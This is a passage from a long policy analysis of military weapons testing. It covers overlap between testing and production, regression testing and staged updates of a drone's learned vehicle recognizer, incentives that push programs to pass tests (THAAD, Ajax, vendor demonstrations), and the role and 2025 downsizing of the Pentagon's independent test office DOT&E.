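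An earlier review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, covered 62 programs from 1940 to 1977. It found no correlation between overlap and whether programs met their goals for cost, schedule and performance.

Birchler and colleagues used a different measure, the share of research and development money that fell in the same years as production money. Across 28 mature programs, this share did not predict growth in either development or production costs. A model relating growth in development costs to how far a program's overlap had departed from its original plan explained about 59% of the variation, but only 13% without one extreme program. The researchers concluded that planners had no valid reason to avoid paying for development and production in the same year.

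That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The measure counts development money as overlap even when it pays for a version that the factory will build years later, and it misses related work such as an unfinished plant. Both samples contain only weapons that reached service, so neither could include DIVAD. Birchler and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out canceled programs could make overlap look safer than it is. Neither study counted faulty weapons in service, so an early jet that never gets its refit could look like a saving.

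Other causes complicate the comparison. *Surveying Cost Growth*, a 2004 research review, cites a finding that urgency, difficult technology and the amount of testing all affect cost growth. *Cost Overruns and Their Precursors* (2014) lists concurrency among the causes that earlier researchers identified, along with shortages of labor and supplies. An urgent program may overlap its phases and also run over budget for reasons unrelated to the overlap.

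The record therefore supports neither a ban on overlapping testing with production nor the view that overlap is harmless. A program office would do better to consider what problems its remaining tests could find and what it would cost to fix them in every unit already built. Pershing I and the F-35 both overlapped testing with production, but the F-35's tests kept finding expensive problems.

### The case for speed and the auditors' reply

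In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons. The overhaul renamed the process the Warfighting Acquisition System and replaced the officials who oversaw groups of programs with "portfolio acquisition executives". Military Times (2026) quotes his reasoning: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk here means the chance of wasting money on a flawed or late weapon, and operational risk means the chance that troops will have to fight without something they need.

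The argument is serious. In June 2025, GAO found that 79 major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver an initial capability, up from 10 years for 82 programs in 2019. A drone designed for an enemy's current vehicles and jammers could be out of date long before it was delivered. Testing that delays a useful weapon can also lead to deaths, and those deaths won't appear in any test report.

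But moving quickly lowers operational risk only if the weapon works. If the drone misses tanks in the snow, a soldier who trusts it may be worse off than one who keeps watching the road. The 158 F-35s brought acquisition risk without the combat capability that was supposed to justify accepting it.

GAO's audit of December 2025 did not argue for slower buying. It recommended testing earlier and more often, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, Military.com's account of the findings. Auditors compared Pentagon policies with four practices of leading companies:

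- involving testers early
- testing in repeated rounds
- using digital twins, which are computer models that engineers keep matched to the real product, along with the linked data behind them
- collecting feedback from users in each round

The policies were not fully consistent with these practices. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which called for test plans to include agreements on how users would give continuing feedback.

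For the drone, this advice means flying a prototype with a few soldiers before the first production order and again after each major change. The army would probably find the shaking camera near month 6, without having to stop the factory. Early rounds can't find faults that appear only in factory-built units under combat conditions. In 2003, Levin set out a similar sequence of testing components alone, then together in a controlled setting, then the full system in a realistic one. He wanted programs to finish developmental testing of the full system before they committed to production, which is a stricter rule than testing in rounds.

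Frequent test rounds also require people who have access to the results. Air Force officials told the auditors that they had trouble getting data promptly for the T-7A, a new training jet. Military Times, citing a later GAO audit, reported that by February 2026 the test office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 active programs on the middle tier, the rapid route to fielding.

### When the model never stops changing

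For a physical weapon, the overlap between testing and production ends when either one finishes, but for a learned model it may never end. Suppose the developers retrain the vehicle recognizer every month and an operational test takes six months. If version 1 enters the test on January 1, units are about to receive version 7 when the evaluators finish on July 1. The test report then describes a model about six versions old, or about eight if the report takes two months to write.

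Parts of the F-35 program have the same lag at a slower pace. Test pilots use a simulator for missions that are too hard to stage in the open air. DOT&E expected the simulator's model of the jet with 30R08 software to be approved for operational testing early in fiscal 2027, at least a year after the test squadrons began dedicated flights with that software.

The army could run a short regression test on every version of the recognizer and a full operational test less often, with a written rule for when the accumulated monthly changes require another full test. This is better than freezing the recognizer during the test, which would make units wait six months for improvements, including any answer to a new kind of camouflage. It is also better than retraining throughout the test, which would leave the report out of date.

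That rule needs a fixed point of comparison. Suppose each new version may find up to one percentage point fewer of the armored vehicles than the version before it. A model could then pass every monthly comparison while falling from 94% to 88% over six updates, below the army's requirement of 90%. Testers should therefore compare each version with the one that went through the operational test, the requirement, and last month's model.

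### Regression tests for a retrained model

Testers can repeat old test cases by running the old and new versions of the recognizer on the same stored images, but a single accuracy score will hide much of what changed.

Suppose the set contains 1,000 armored vehicles, of which the old version finds 920 and the new one 930. A case-by-case comparison shows that the new version finds 50 vehicles that the old one misses, and misses 40 that the old one finds. If 30 of those 40 are wheeled troop carriers seen from behind, the new version is worse for units that face such carriers. The net gain of 10 could also easily be due to chance. The versions disagree on 90 vehicles, so the standard error of the difference is about the square root of 90, or 9.5. The test is therefore only weak evidence that the new version is better overall.

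Testing on stored images can't show whether the new version runs too slowly on the drone's computer or crashes the radio link. DOT&E describes a fault of this kind in the system that the US military uses to order and distribute encryption keys. An upgrade broke the connections of a function that sends keys over a network. So the monthly test needs some flights with the complete drone, even if most of the cases are stored images.

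A change to the recognizer should restart testing from the beginning only if it could alter what the earlier test measured.

| Change | What happens to the earlier evidence | What testers should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New layout on the operator's screen | Accuracy results stand, but results with operators do not | A short trial with soldiers |
| New threshold for the label "armored" | Both error rates change | Recalculation from saved scores, then a trial with soldiers |
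| Retraining on more images | Accuracy results no longer apply | The full regression set and sample flights |
| New camera or onboard computer | Accuracy results no longer apply, even with the same model | New images from that camera and flights with the new equipment |
| Use in a new region or season | Results still describe the old conditions only | Trials in the new conditions |

A threshold change is the easiest to test. If the drone saved the model's score for every vehicle, testers can work out both error rates at any threshold without flying again. A camera change is easy to overlook because the model's parameters stay the same. The F-35's TR-3 software was meant to reproduce existing functions on new computers, yet the F-35 program judged its latest completed version unsuitable for operational testing. Moving the same capability to new hardware was a large enough change to need a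 new test program.

Retraining on a handful of images is a harder case, because the developers may believe the change is small but can't confirm that by reading the parameters. They should therefore have to show that the earlier test results still hold.

### Staged release and rollback

No regression test will catch every fault, so the army can limit how many drones a bad update reaches. It can first run the new version alongside the old one, saving the new version's labels without showing them to the operator. It can then send the update to five drones, later to one battalion and finally to the whole fleet.

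Each stage must last long enough that a rare failure would probably appear. If an update causes a failure in one flight out of 100, and five drones make 20 flights each, there is about a 37% chance that no failure will occur. After 300 flights, that chance falls to about 5%.

Somebody must also notice the failures. An operator will see the screen go blank, but may never learn that the recognizer missed a tank. Even obvious failures can go unrecorded. F-35 pilots sometimes have to reset the jet's mission systems in flight, but they have historically underreported these resets, and the maintenance system can't log them automatically. DOT&E has asked the program to record them without relying on pilots. The drones should likewise log crashes and restarts, and save a sample of images for people to check.

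If an update fails, units can roll back to the previous version. This is often the fastest repair because nobody has to understand the fault first. Submarine captains could likewise set their torpedoes shallower before the navy had explained the depth error. But the old version has to remain on the drone and work with whatever else has changed since. If headquarters now expects a new message format, the old recognizer may be unable to report. Rollback also restores the old faults, including the one the update was supposed to fix.

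Staging updates leaves units with different versions. This already happens with the American military's Global Command and Control System, which gives commanders a shared picture of friendly and enemy forces. Each site decides when to upgrade, and the developer's test environment doesn't reproduce every site's configuration, so testers evaluate each release again at particular sites after it has gone into service. This is reasonable for a system that changes so often, although the first users of each release bear more of the risk.

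If the fault is in the recognizer, the army can send a corrected model to all 120 drones in a night, so finding the fault late adds little to the cost of refitting the 90 drones. But the faulty version may already have caused serious harm if a patrol trusted it. And if the better model needs more computing power than the drones have, technicians must still open all 120.

Easy updates also let one bad version reach every unit in the same night, and they weaken the reason to find faults before release, because developers can promise a correction next month. The F-35's long run of 30R08 iterations came from a program that was supposed to deliver in small, quick steps. The pressure to update quickly is likely to grow, since the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 also favors speed.

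The army should therefore decide before the operational test which changes will invalidate its results, and list them in the report beside the version number tested. A unit that receives version 7 could then check whether anyone has tested the model on its drones.

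## Removing the pressure to pass

Repeating a test after every update reveals faults only if the program office wants to find them, and it often has reasons not to. Suppose the officer running the army's drone program has a two-year posting, and Congress decides the program's budget each year. A snow trial this winter might show that the recognizer finds only 60% of armored vehicles, and officials could then cut next year's budget. If the officer postpones the trial, the budget request goes forward with the developer's estimate of 90%, and a successor will be in charge by next winter. The officer hasn't lied and may expect the recognizer to do well.

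David Walker, then the head of GAO, described similar incentives to a Senate subcommittee in *Employing Best Practices Can Shape Better Weapon System Decisions* (Walker, 2000). He said programs competed for money before anyone knew much about the weapon, so managers made their uncertain estimates fit the money available. The main development phase could last eight to ten years and outlast several managers, so the manager who committed to a cost and schedule was not the one who had to meet them. Finding a problem early brought few rewards, and a manager could be better off not knowing whether a technology worked than knowing that it didn't.

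### How leading companies treated failed tests

GAO's *A More Constructive Test Approach Is Key to Better Weapon System Outcomes* (2000) compared four weapon programs with five companies: AT&T, Boeing, DuPont, General Electric and Intel. One company used "late-cycle churn" to mean the scramble to fix a serious problem found late in development. To avoid it, the companies checked that a product had reached three levels of maturity, in the sequence Levin later set out: parts alone, parts together in a controlled setting, and parts together in a realistic one. For the drone, the second level might mean labeling known vehicles on a closed track, and the third might mean soldiers flying it over a real road in bad weather.

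The companies reached the first two levels early, so they found few surprises at the third. Weapon programs tended to attempt all three at once, in flight tests.

Boeing changed its testing after its 747-400 airliner, delivered in 1990, had problems that took 300 engineers to fix. For the 777-200, it linked more than 60 laboratories and ran about 2,000 hours of tests that combined real aircraft equipment with simulated flight. Flight tests still found problems, but few new ones. After Intel had to replace more than a million flawed Pentium processors at a cost of about $500 million, it more than tripled its validation staff and asked them, not the designers, whether a design was ready to become a prototype. By its own estimate, Intel then found 95% of faults before making any chips, and new processors took no longer to develop than before.

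DuPont redefined a failed test as one that produced no useful information. It also often rewarded teams that could show the company should stop spending on their own project. Managers could be this candid because a company that approved a product committed the money for its whole development, so a bad result didn't threaten later funding.

GAO chose the companies for their strong records, and much of the evidence came from their own officials, so the comparison doesn't show how a typical company behaves. Boeing's before-and-after experience is more persuasive, although the company also adopted new design software for the 777-200. The incentives also differ, because companies face customers who can refuse to buy, while the Pentagon's program managers compete for approval from officials and Congress.

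The weapon programs had usually started with less proven technology than the companies had. GAO's *Best Commercial Practices Can Improve Program Outcomes* (1999) reports that programs that later had cost and schedule trouble began with key technologies at levels three and four on a nine-level readiness scale. At level four, a technology has been demonstrated in a laboratory, but not in a usable form. The companies waited for level eight, when the technology has worked in its final form and under the intended conditions.

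The July 2000 audit gives several examples of what followed when managers skipped tests or planned on good results.

| Program | What managers left out or assumed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| DarkStar reconnaissance drone | Built no ground replica of its hydraulic and mechanical systems, and flew again before resolving problems from the first flight | Crashed on its second flight; cost doubled and the two-year schedule grew to almost five |
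| SLAM-ER, a Navy missile | Left the known problems of the missile's predecessor out of the test plan | Only 5 of 11 firings by ordinary users succeeded |
| Army cargo trailer | Signed a five-year production contract before testing the design | The army bought about 6,700 trailers that were unsafe and damaged the trucks towing them |
| F-22 fighter | Assumed a 15% software error rate, although two earlier aircraft had rates of 60% and 100% | Test pilots flew 200 of 1,400 planned hours before the factory began building jets for the fleet |

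SLAM-ER is the most instructive case because its developers had already run more than 6,200 tests. Some flight tests were arranged to succeed. In one, the ground crew heated the target area to help the missile's heat-sensing seeker. The test pilots also knew the missile so well that they could work around faults, such as frozen video, that ordinary pilots could not. Testers had repeatedly asked the program manager to investigate problems with the missile's predecessor. When they later criticized SLAM-ER, program officials thought they were trying to get it canceled.

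Testers can also contribute to this hostility. One program manager told GAO that testers insisted on checking requirements the users had already backed away from, because the regulations supported them. Such tests cost money without producing useful information.

### Schedules that assume success

The F-22's planners assumed that ground tests would reveal no hardware or software problems and that every flight would be productive. Such a schedule is fragile. If the drone must get through ten independent test events, each with an 85% chance of passing the first time, the chance that all ten do so is 0.85^10, or about 20%. The schedule therefore has about an 80% chance of slipping, even though each event is likely to pass.

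Suppose each failure takes two months to fix and retest, and every retest passes. The program would average 1.5 failures and three months of delay. With four months of spare time, enough for two failures, it would stay on schedule 82% of the time. Without spare time, each event would need about a 98% chance of passing to match that. But the plan with spare time is four months longer, so it may lose funding to a rival plan that leaves it out.

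Real test results are rarely independent. If poor workmanship affects many parts, or managers skip the same kind of check on all of them, failures tend to come in runs.

### THAAD and the "rush to failure"

This happened to the Theater High Altitude Area Defense system, or THAAD, which the US Army was developing to hit and destroy incoming ballistic missiles. The army planned to field an early version in just under five years for $2.5 billion. To meet that deadline, managers cut ground tests and overruled the testers who objected. The company making the seeker, which finds and tracks the target, had no money to test it in a simulation with real hardware, so its engineers built a test article from parts they found around the factory. The contractor also left out the usual test instruments, which testers said the program manager considered too heavy, and engineers then had trouble working out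 why a flight had failed.

Flight testing began in 1995. The first flight tested only propulsion and basic missile functions, and the next eight flights all failed. The causes included software errors, short circuits and faulty seeker electronics. A fairly standard preflight test could have found the software fault that made the fourth flight fail, and testing the seeker alone should have revealed the contamination that made the sixth fail. Eight failures in a row are unlikely to be bad luck, since even a missile with only a 30% chance of success on each flight would fail eight times in a row about 6% of the time.

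In September 1997, GAO recommended a slower test program (Congressional Research Service, 1999). In February 1998, an expert panel led by retired Air Force general Larry Welch said American missile defense programs were in a "rush to failure" (Cerniello, *Panel Criticizes U.S. 'Rush' To Deploy Missile Defense Systems*, 1998). According to Government Executive's *Rush to Failure* (1998), the flight failures had come from subsystems that engineers usually consider low-risk, and the panel blamed poor design and fabrication, weak ground checks and schedule pressure. The Acronym Institute quotes the panel as also blaming "a fundamental misunderstanding of the purpose of developmental testing".

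Spring (1998), in *The ABM Treaty--Not Political Pressure*, disputed the panel's explanation, arguing that the urgent threat of missile attack was driving the pace and that the charge of undue political pressure was unfounded. Even if he was right about the threat, it was a poor reason to skip ground tests, because skipping them didn't get the weapon to troops sooner. The early version took more than eight years and cost $4.2 billion, and officials eventually dropped the requirement to field it.

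After four independent reviews and a major restructuring, THAAD hit its targets on its tenth and eleventh flights in 1999. National missile defense, a separate program the panel had also criticized, improved less clearly. Boese reports in *NMD Program Again Criticized by Independent Review Panel* that the panel's follow-up review found that restructuring had reduced the risks but that test delays and hardware shortages remained.

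### Whether tolerating failure wastes money

An official paying for interceptors could object that tolerating failed tests is expensive. THAAD's early version cost $1.7 billion more than planned, and managers who expect failures to be forgiven may launch missiles that aren't ready.

THAAD improved after failing often. Its seeker contractor told GAO that the failures had helped, because the delays gave a new seeker time to mature. But two hits are weak evidence of reliability, since a missile that hits half the time will hit twice in a row a quarter of the time. THAAD also used expensive flight tests to learn lessons that a bench test could have taught. Intel's experience is a better argument for tolerating failure because most of its failures occurred in simulations, before it had made any chips.

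The objection is right about some failures. For each failure, an official can ask whether an earlier, cheaper test would have found the same fault. If so, the program should add that test before flying again. If not, the failure was probably worth its cost.

Tolerance of failure also needs a limit. GAO found that poor test results rarely ended a weapon program (the Sergeant York gun was an exception) and usually led to more time and money. DarkStar's managers improved its simulations and component tests after the crash, and program officials thought the later versions showed promise, but the Pentagon canceled it for lack of funds before anyone had determined its military use. The army could decide before testing that it will stop paying for the recognizer if it still finds fewer than 80% of armored vehicles after three rounds of retraining. Without such a rule, each request for one more attempt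 can sound reasonable.

### Ajax and the reports that grew more hopeful

A test can work as intended and still fail to protect anyone if its results don't reach the people making decisions. Ajax is a family of armored vehicles that General Dynamics builds for the British Army, which ordered 589 of them. *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (Sheldon, 2023) examined why senior officials and ministers learned so late that the program was in trouble. Clive Sheldon, a senior barrister, led the independent review at the defense secretary's request.

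The army was due to have its first usable group of vehicles, a milestone called initial operating capability, in July 2020. Officials treated the date as "immovable", so when the forecast slipped to September 2021, they reduced the number and capability of the vehicles required. In July 2019 the army's program director put the chance of meeting this reduced target at 30%, and by September at 10%. The October report to the defense ministry's head office called the date "challenging" but "achievable".

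Any reasonable reader would have expected "achievable" to mean better odds than 10%, though the word was strictly accurate. Sheldon found no misconduct. The official accountable for the program had relied on a more hopeful colleague who oversaw land equipment. People also restated information in their own words as it moved up the chain, often making it milder, which Sheldon called the "glossing effect". One team member was willing to say that the schedule was unrealistic but not to write it down, because doing so might be "career limiting".

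Trial crews reported worrying vibration in December 2019, but ministers heard nothing about it until November 2020. Staff described the most senior leaders as respected and approachable, so fear doesn't fully explain the delay. Officers lower down kept the problem to themselves, partly because they wanted firm evidence first and partly because army culture made asking for help feel like failure.

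Sheldon recommended that briefings include dissenting views and that staff be able to take concerns to a senior person outside the program. By November 2023 the ministry said it had completed half of his 24 recommendations (Markson, 2023, *MoD creates more routes for officials to raise safety concerns following review*). A minister had already told Parliament that the project had "turned the corner" (BBC, *Systemic failures found in MoD Ajax vehicle review*).

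The same problem then returned. The ministry declared initial operating capability on November 6, 2025, and later that month 35 personnel reported noise and vibration symptoms during an exercise. According to *‘Angry is an understatement’* (Markson, 2026), a ministerial review found that people had raised problems but that these had not reached the right level. The minister, Luke Pollard, withdrew the declaration in January 2026.

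The army's investigation found a combination of causes, according to Shephard's *UK plans to adopt “phased approach to restarting” British Army Ajax programme*. A procurement general told MPs that the vehicle was safe if crews operated and maintained it to specification, according to Portal Obronny's *Przyszłość programu Ajax pod znakiem zapytania*. But a later review by the engineer Jonathan Simcock concluded that the ministry had been wrong to declare Ajax operational and that quality and safety problems remained, according to Novinky's *Britská obrněná vozidla Ajax dál pronásledují problémy s kvalitou a bezpečností* (2026).

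The ministry then approved another £2.2 billion (Felstead, 2026, *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax*), which raised the cost to more than £14 million per vehicle (Thomas, 2026, *British Army's Ajax cost now exceeds £14m per vehicle*). Candid reporting would not have prevented the technical faults, so at most part of that cost can come from bad news not being passed on. Still, the problem's return suggests that new channels for dissent aren't enough when a program is under pressure to declare success.

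### Vendor demonstrations and learned models

Companies selling learned models are under the same pressure and have easy ways to make a model look good. Suppose a vendor's recognizer finds 85% of armored vehicles, below the army's 90% requirement. The vendor runs ten trials of 100 armored vehicles each and shows the army the best one. Each trial has about a 10% chance of reaching 90% by luck, so the chance that at least one does is about 65%. The result would be real even though the recognizer falls short, so the army needs to know how many trials the vendor ran to interpret it.

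Vendors can also choose easy conditions for a demonstration, such as a dry road at noon with no trucks that resemble tanks. Similarly, a vendor that selects its own benchmark can pick the image collection that most resembles its training data, so a high score may be a poor guide to performance on the army's roads. A demonstration can still show that the drone flies and that its software runs, which is useful early in a program.

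Competition makes the selection problem worse. Suppose three vendors have recognizers that each find 85% of armored vehicles, but the vendors estimate 82%, 86% and 93%. If the army believes the estimates, it will choose the vendor that overestimated the most. The program office must then defend the 93% figure when it asks for next year's money. A rapid contract gives the army less time to check the claims, so a short trial on the army's own road, with the same vehicles for every vendor, is more useful than another round of proposals.

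Companies that develop autonomous weapons often defend failed tests as a normal part of working quickly. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats from Anduril, an American weapons company, had failed during a Navy test off California that May, and that a ground test had damaged the engine of the company's uncrewed jet. Anduril replied that such problems are typical of weapons development and that its engineers were making progress.

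That defense resembles Boeing's and Intel's, and it may be sound, but THAAD's managers could have offered it too after their fourth failure. Anduril could support its case by showing what each failure taught its engineers and why a cheaper test would not have revealed the fault. These incidents are also weak evidence about learned models, because damage to a jet engine reveals little about autonomy software.

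A developer can run a learned recognizer on thousands of stored images overnight and find out where it fails without destroying anything, so there is less excuse for saving difficult cases until the operational test. But the developer can also retrain the model until it passes one fixed test, and it may improve on that test much more than on real roads.

### Changing the incentives

GAO originally recommended that the Pentagon avoid holding major tests in the same budget year as major funding decisions. The department objected that this would delay weapons and raise costs, so GAO replaced it with the maturity requirement, which the department also rejected. The original idea deserves another look because, if the army funded the drone through the winter trial and the repairs likely to follow, a bad result in January would not immediately threaten the program. GAO also suggested fully funding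 the efforts of managers who identify a high risk early, which would reward candor.

Reports should also give numbers. "A 10% chance of meeting the July date" is much harder to soften than "challenging but achievable", and a reader can later check whether a manager's estimates tend to be too high. Contracts could require vendors to log every trial, including failures, and hand over the log with the results.

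Until the incentives change, officials can look for signs that someone has planned a test to pass:

- The schedule leaves no time to fix faults and repeat tests.
- Planners assume fewer faults than similar programs had, without explaining why.
- The plan omits known problems from an earlier version.
- The developer's own experts operate the weapon, or prepare the target, in ways that troops could not.
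- The test article lacks the instruments needed to explain a failure.
- Officials keep the date but reduce what the weapon must do to meet it.
- The vendor chose the site or the data, or can't say how many trials it ran.
- The summary for senior officials leaves out the testers' objections.

Engineers should fly a prototype drone in good weather before trying snow, so an easy first test is reasonable. It becomes a problem when officials treat the good-weather result as evidence that the drone is ready for winter.

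## Assigning an independent tester

The officer who runs the drone program wants it to succeed, so that officer should not decide whether a good-weather result is enough. In the United States, people outside the program office make that judgment. Each service has its own operational test agency, which plans and runs the trials. The Pentagon test office reviews the plans, watches the trials and writes a separate evaluation. The army's testers still work for the army, which wants the drone, whereas the Pentagon test office answers to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress.

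### Why Congress created the office

Congress created the independent testing office DOT&E in 1983, after troops' M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the army's Sergeant York gun (DIVAD) had performed embarrassingly in tests, according to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. The Senate approved it 91 to 5, according to a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026).

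In 1986 Congress gave the office a second duty, overseeing live-fire testing, because of a controversy over the Bradley, an armored vehicle that carries infantry. Critics said that the army's tests of how well the Bradley survived a hit were unrealistic, and army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about its performance, Military Times reports. POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits* credits tests by James Burton, an Air Force officer, with saving lives by forcing the army to rework the Bradley's armor and fire protection. POGO campaigns for independent testing, and lives saved are hard to count, so the redesign itself is firmer evidence that the earlier tests had missed something.

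### What it approves and what it cannot stop

The office's greatest power is over test plans. Every program on its oversight list needs the office to approve a master plan, which sets out all the testing, the money for it and the standards for judging the results. A major program also needs the office to approve its operational test plan before operational testing can begin. From fiscal 2010 to 2014 the office approved 245 master plans and 375 operational test plans and disapproved 14 documents, about 2% of the total, according to GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015). This low rate understates the office's influence, because most of the argument takes place before a plan reaches the director, who can also withhold approval until the plan improves.

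The office has much less power over what happens to the weapon. In 2014 it refused to approve the master plan for a Marine Corps radar called G/ATOR because it thought the plan for improving the radar's reliability was unrealistic. Officials approved low-rate production anyway. The Navy then commissioned a panel, which found that some reliability requirements were unrelated to the radar's mission and that the predictions were technically deficient. The office had raised similar objections before the production decision.

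The Navy's P-8A, an aircraft that hunts submarines, is a more balanced case. The office advised the Navy to consider delaying initial operational testing because of known hardware and software faults, but the Navy finished the testing in 2013. About a month before it began, the Navy had postponed testing the aircraft's wide-area search for submarines to wait for a better sensor system. The office then reported that the P-8A couldn't do the full range of its submarine-hunting tasks. Navy officials objected to being marked down for something they had deliberately postponed. The office replied that wide-area search was a key reason for buying the aircraft, and said it would not submit the report needed for full production until the two sides agreed on how to test the next version. They agreed, and production went ahead on schedule with a much stronger test plan.

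The director therefore has leverage, because they can withhold a document that the law requires, but officials can sometimes proceed without it. Initial operational testing in 2002 showed that PAC-3, a new version of Patriot, did not meet all its key performance requirements. Officials postponed the decision on full-rate production. Twelve years later the army was still buying the missiles in two-year batches without that decision, according to DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014). The army responded to the findings by changing the software and running a trial with users on each major version. But, as with the F-35, the rule against full-rate production did little to stop steady buying below that rate.

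### What its reports have found

In fiscal 2004 DOT&E reported on 14 systems and found two not effective and seven not suitable. By then it had judged 36 of 126 systems (29%) less than suitable. A few years later, when the total had reached 144, it reported on another eight. It found seven of them effective but only four suitable, and blamed poor reliability above all. DiPetto (2008), in *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results*, estimated that about half of the programs finishing initial operational testing had not been found both effective and suitable. He was a deputy director of developmental testing at the Pentagon, so he was criticizing his own side's work. The Pentagon had already been worried enough by the pattern to ask for an inquiry into its causes, which became the Defense Science Board's *Developmental Test & Evaluation*.

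These shares are old, and they cover only programs large or sensitive enough for the office to oversee. A high share of bad verdicts does not count against the testing, because a test that exposes an unreliable radar has worked. But the office complained in its fiscal 2004 report that more systems were going to the field even though testing had found them unsuitable. How often a bad report changed a decision would be a better measure of the office's value than the number of bad reports.

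According to DOT&E's review of fiscal 2014, about half of the new problems that appear in operational testing can't be found earlier because they need realistic conditions. The other half presumably could have been found sooner. In the same year, 30% of the programs in operational testing showed only problems that people already knew about.

DOT&E also gives warnings before its final verdict. In fiscal 2015 it listed 48 programs whose early tests had shown significant problems that could affect its later opinion if left uncorrected. For the drone, such a warning in the spring would leave the summer for collecting snow images from somewhere cold.

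### The charge that it causes delay

Program offices have long complained that the testers ask for too much. Congress had GAO investigate, and GAO asked the services to name programs that had significant disputes with the testing office. They named 42 of the 454 programs that the office oversaw between fiscal 2010 and 2014. GAO examined ten of the most serious cases and concluded that the office had valid concerns in all ten. This is stronger evidence than a random sample would have been, because the list came from the side making the complaints.

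Three of the ten disputes had large consequences.

| Program | What the office wanted | Cost or delay, as estimated in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| DDG-51 Flight III destroyer | An uncrewed ship with the new radar and combat system, so that testers could fire missiles at it from close range | $320–470 million, of which the Navy might recover about $230 million by reusing the equipment |
| F-35 | Test ranges and laboratories able to imitate current electronic threats | About $491 million, paid from outside the F-35 budget |
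| CVN 78 aircraft carrier | An underwater explosion near the ship before its first deployment | Deployment one to six months late; waiting for the next carrier would have put the test off by five to seven years |

The sums are large, though some of the money went to test equipment that other programs could use. The F-35 office agreed that the jet should face current threats and objected only to paying for the ranges. A study commissioned by the Office of the Secretary of Defense then supported the testers. The destroyer dispute is harder to judge. The Navy argued that combining trials on a crewed ship, trials on an existing uncrewed ship and tests on land balanced cost and risk better. The testers answered that safety rules for crewed ships prevented realistic close-range trials, and that earlier uncrewed tests had exposed faults that nothing else could have.

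The other seven disputes cost less. Marine Corps officials said that a new combat helmet fell about 12 months behind schedule and went $2 million over budget during testing, partly because the office had imposed a new standard protocol. But a manufacturing change during that time had weakened the helmet, and it failed a small-arms fire test. After the Army had tried several times to deploy an upgraded database of fingerprints and similar records, two military commands asked the office to step in. Program officials later credited the office with helping to get the system tested and deployed when they needed it.

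Operational testing adds about 1% to a program's total acquisition cost on average, by the office's own estimate from 78 programs. Managers can still find this a large expense because it comes late, when development money is running out. If the drone program costs $400 million and has only $20 million left for its last year of development, testing at 1% would take $4 million, a fifth of what is left.

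The office's study of delays looked at 115 programs that had slipped by at least six months. Most had more than one cause:

- Tests had revealed a performance problem that needed fixing in 87 programs.
- Funding, scheduling or management problems affected 72.
- Manufacturing, software or integration problems affected 61.
- Trouble with the testing itself, such as a missing target or ship, affected 26, and every one of these also had another cause.

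DOT&E concluded that testing rarely delays a program and that the faults it finds cause the delays. This is sound as long as the faults matter in combat. But if a requirement is excessive, insisting that a weapon meet it causes the delay, and the study doesn't separate these cases from the rest. Its five categories also leave out time spent waiting for DOT&E to approve a test plan, which service officials complained about to GAO. The officials described plans that DOT&E's working staff had accepted and its senior officials then rejected. Slow approval seems the fairest of the charges against the office, and a deadline for reviewing plans would address it if the office had enough reviewers to meet the deadline.

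DOT&E found that delays were longer when a problem first appeared in operational testing than when it appeared in developmental testing, because by the operational stage the design is set and harder to change.

### The charge that it duplicates the services' work

The services run the tests and write the first evaluation, so the office's report is a second opinion. A former senior defense official made this point in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), saying that a smaller office was unlikely to make equipment less safe because the services have robust testing organizations of their own. The official would worry more about a change in testing standards.

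A second opinion is redundant when it agrees with the first, but nobody knows beforehand whether it will. The two opinions differed in several of GAO's ten cases. In one, the Army's test agency planned to test a new bridge-laying vehicle at Aberdeen Proving Ground, with 36 cycles of laying the bridge and picking it up. The Pentagon test office calculated that the test needed at least 65 cycles and judged the site unrealistic. Another Army test organization agreed about the site, and the test moved to Fort Hood with at least 66 cycles. So the services' testers don't simply side with the buyers, but the Army had approved the weaker plan before an outsider questioned it.

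The office and the Army disagreed more sharply over Paladin, a self-propelled howitzer. The office pointed out that the specified armor would not protect the crew against the threats that had justified buying the vehicle. The Army responded by changing the requirement so that Paladin would drive only on cleared routes. The office cited recent operations in which such an assumption had not held, and the Pentagon's acquisition chief ordered the Army to develop armor for the underside. Five sets cost an estimated $1.6 million. A tester limited to checking the vehicle against its written requirement would have had to pass it.

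### The cuts of 2025

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian posts, 15 military staff and one senior executive. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), says an internal review found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery. It promises savings of more than $300 million a year, without showing how. It also ended the office's contractor support within seven days.

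The fall from 126 to 30 refers to authorized posts. Only 106 of the 126 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office later recovered to 45 posts, but unevenly. GAO reports that by January 2026 the cyber group had nine of its original ten posts, the space and strategic weapons group had nine of 14, and the land warfare group had five of 19. An army drone could easily be assigned to the land warfare group.

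The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs to 173 in fiscal 2025, after holding between 237 and 266 from fiscal 2021 to 2024. POGO, which counts only programs listed for operational testing, reports a drop from 251 to 152. The Army's new standard rifle, the XM7, was among the programs removed. Staff cuts don't explain the whole decline. Military Times reports that some programs had finished testing, others had merged or ended, and in some cases the office decided it no longer needed to watch them. Even with the shorter list, each civilian post now covers nearly four programs on average, up from about two.

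GAO's June 2026 audit described the effects. Staff took on programs in fields they didn't know, and the auditors named a gap in electronic warfare, which covers jamming and deceiving an enemy's sensors. The office had earlier found the F-35's test ranges inadequate in that field. GAO also found that the office lost access to test data for about two months when the contractor support stopped, because the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, runs the database. Staff had a smaller amount of secure space for classified work. The senior deputies, whose rank roughly matched a two-star general's, were gone, and ordinary program reviewers took on their roles on top of their own jobs. Bad news in the Ajax program grew milder each time it moved up the chain, which suggests why rank might matter.

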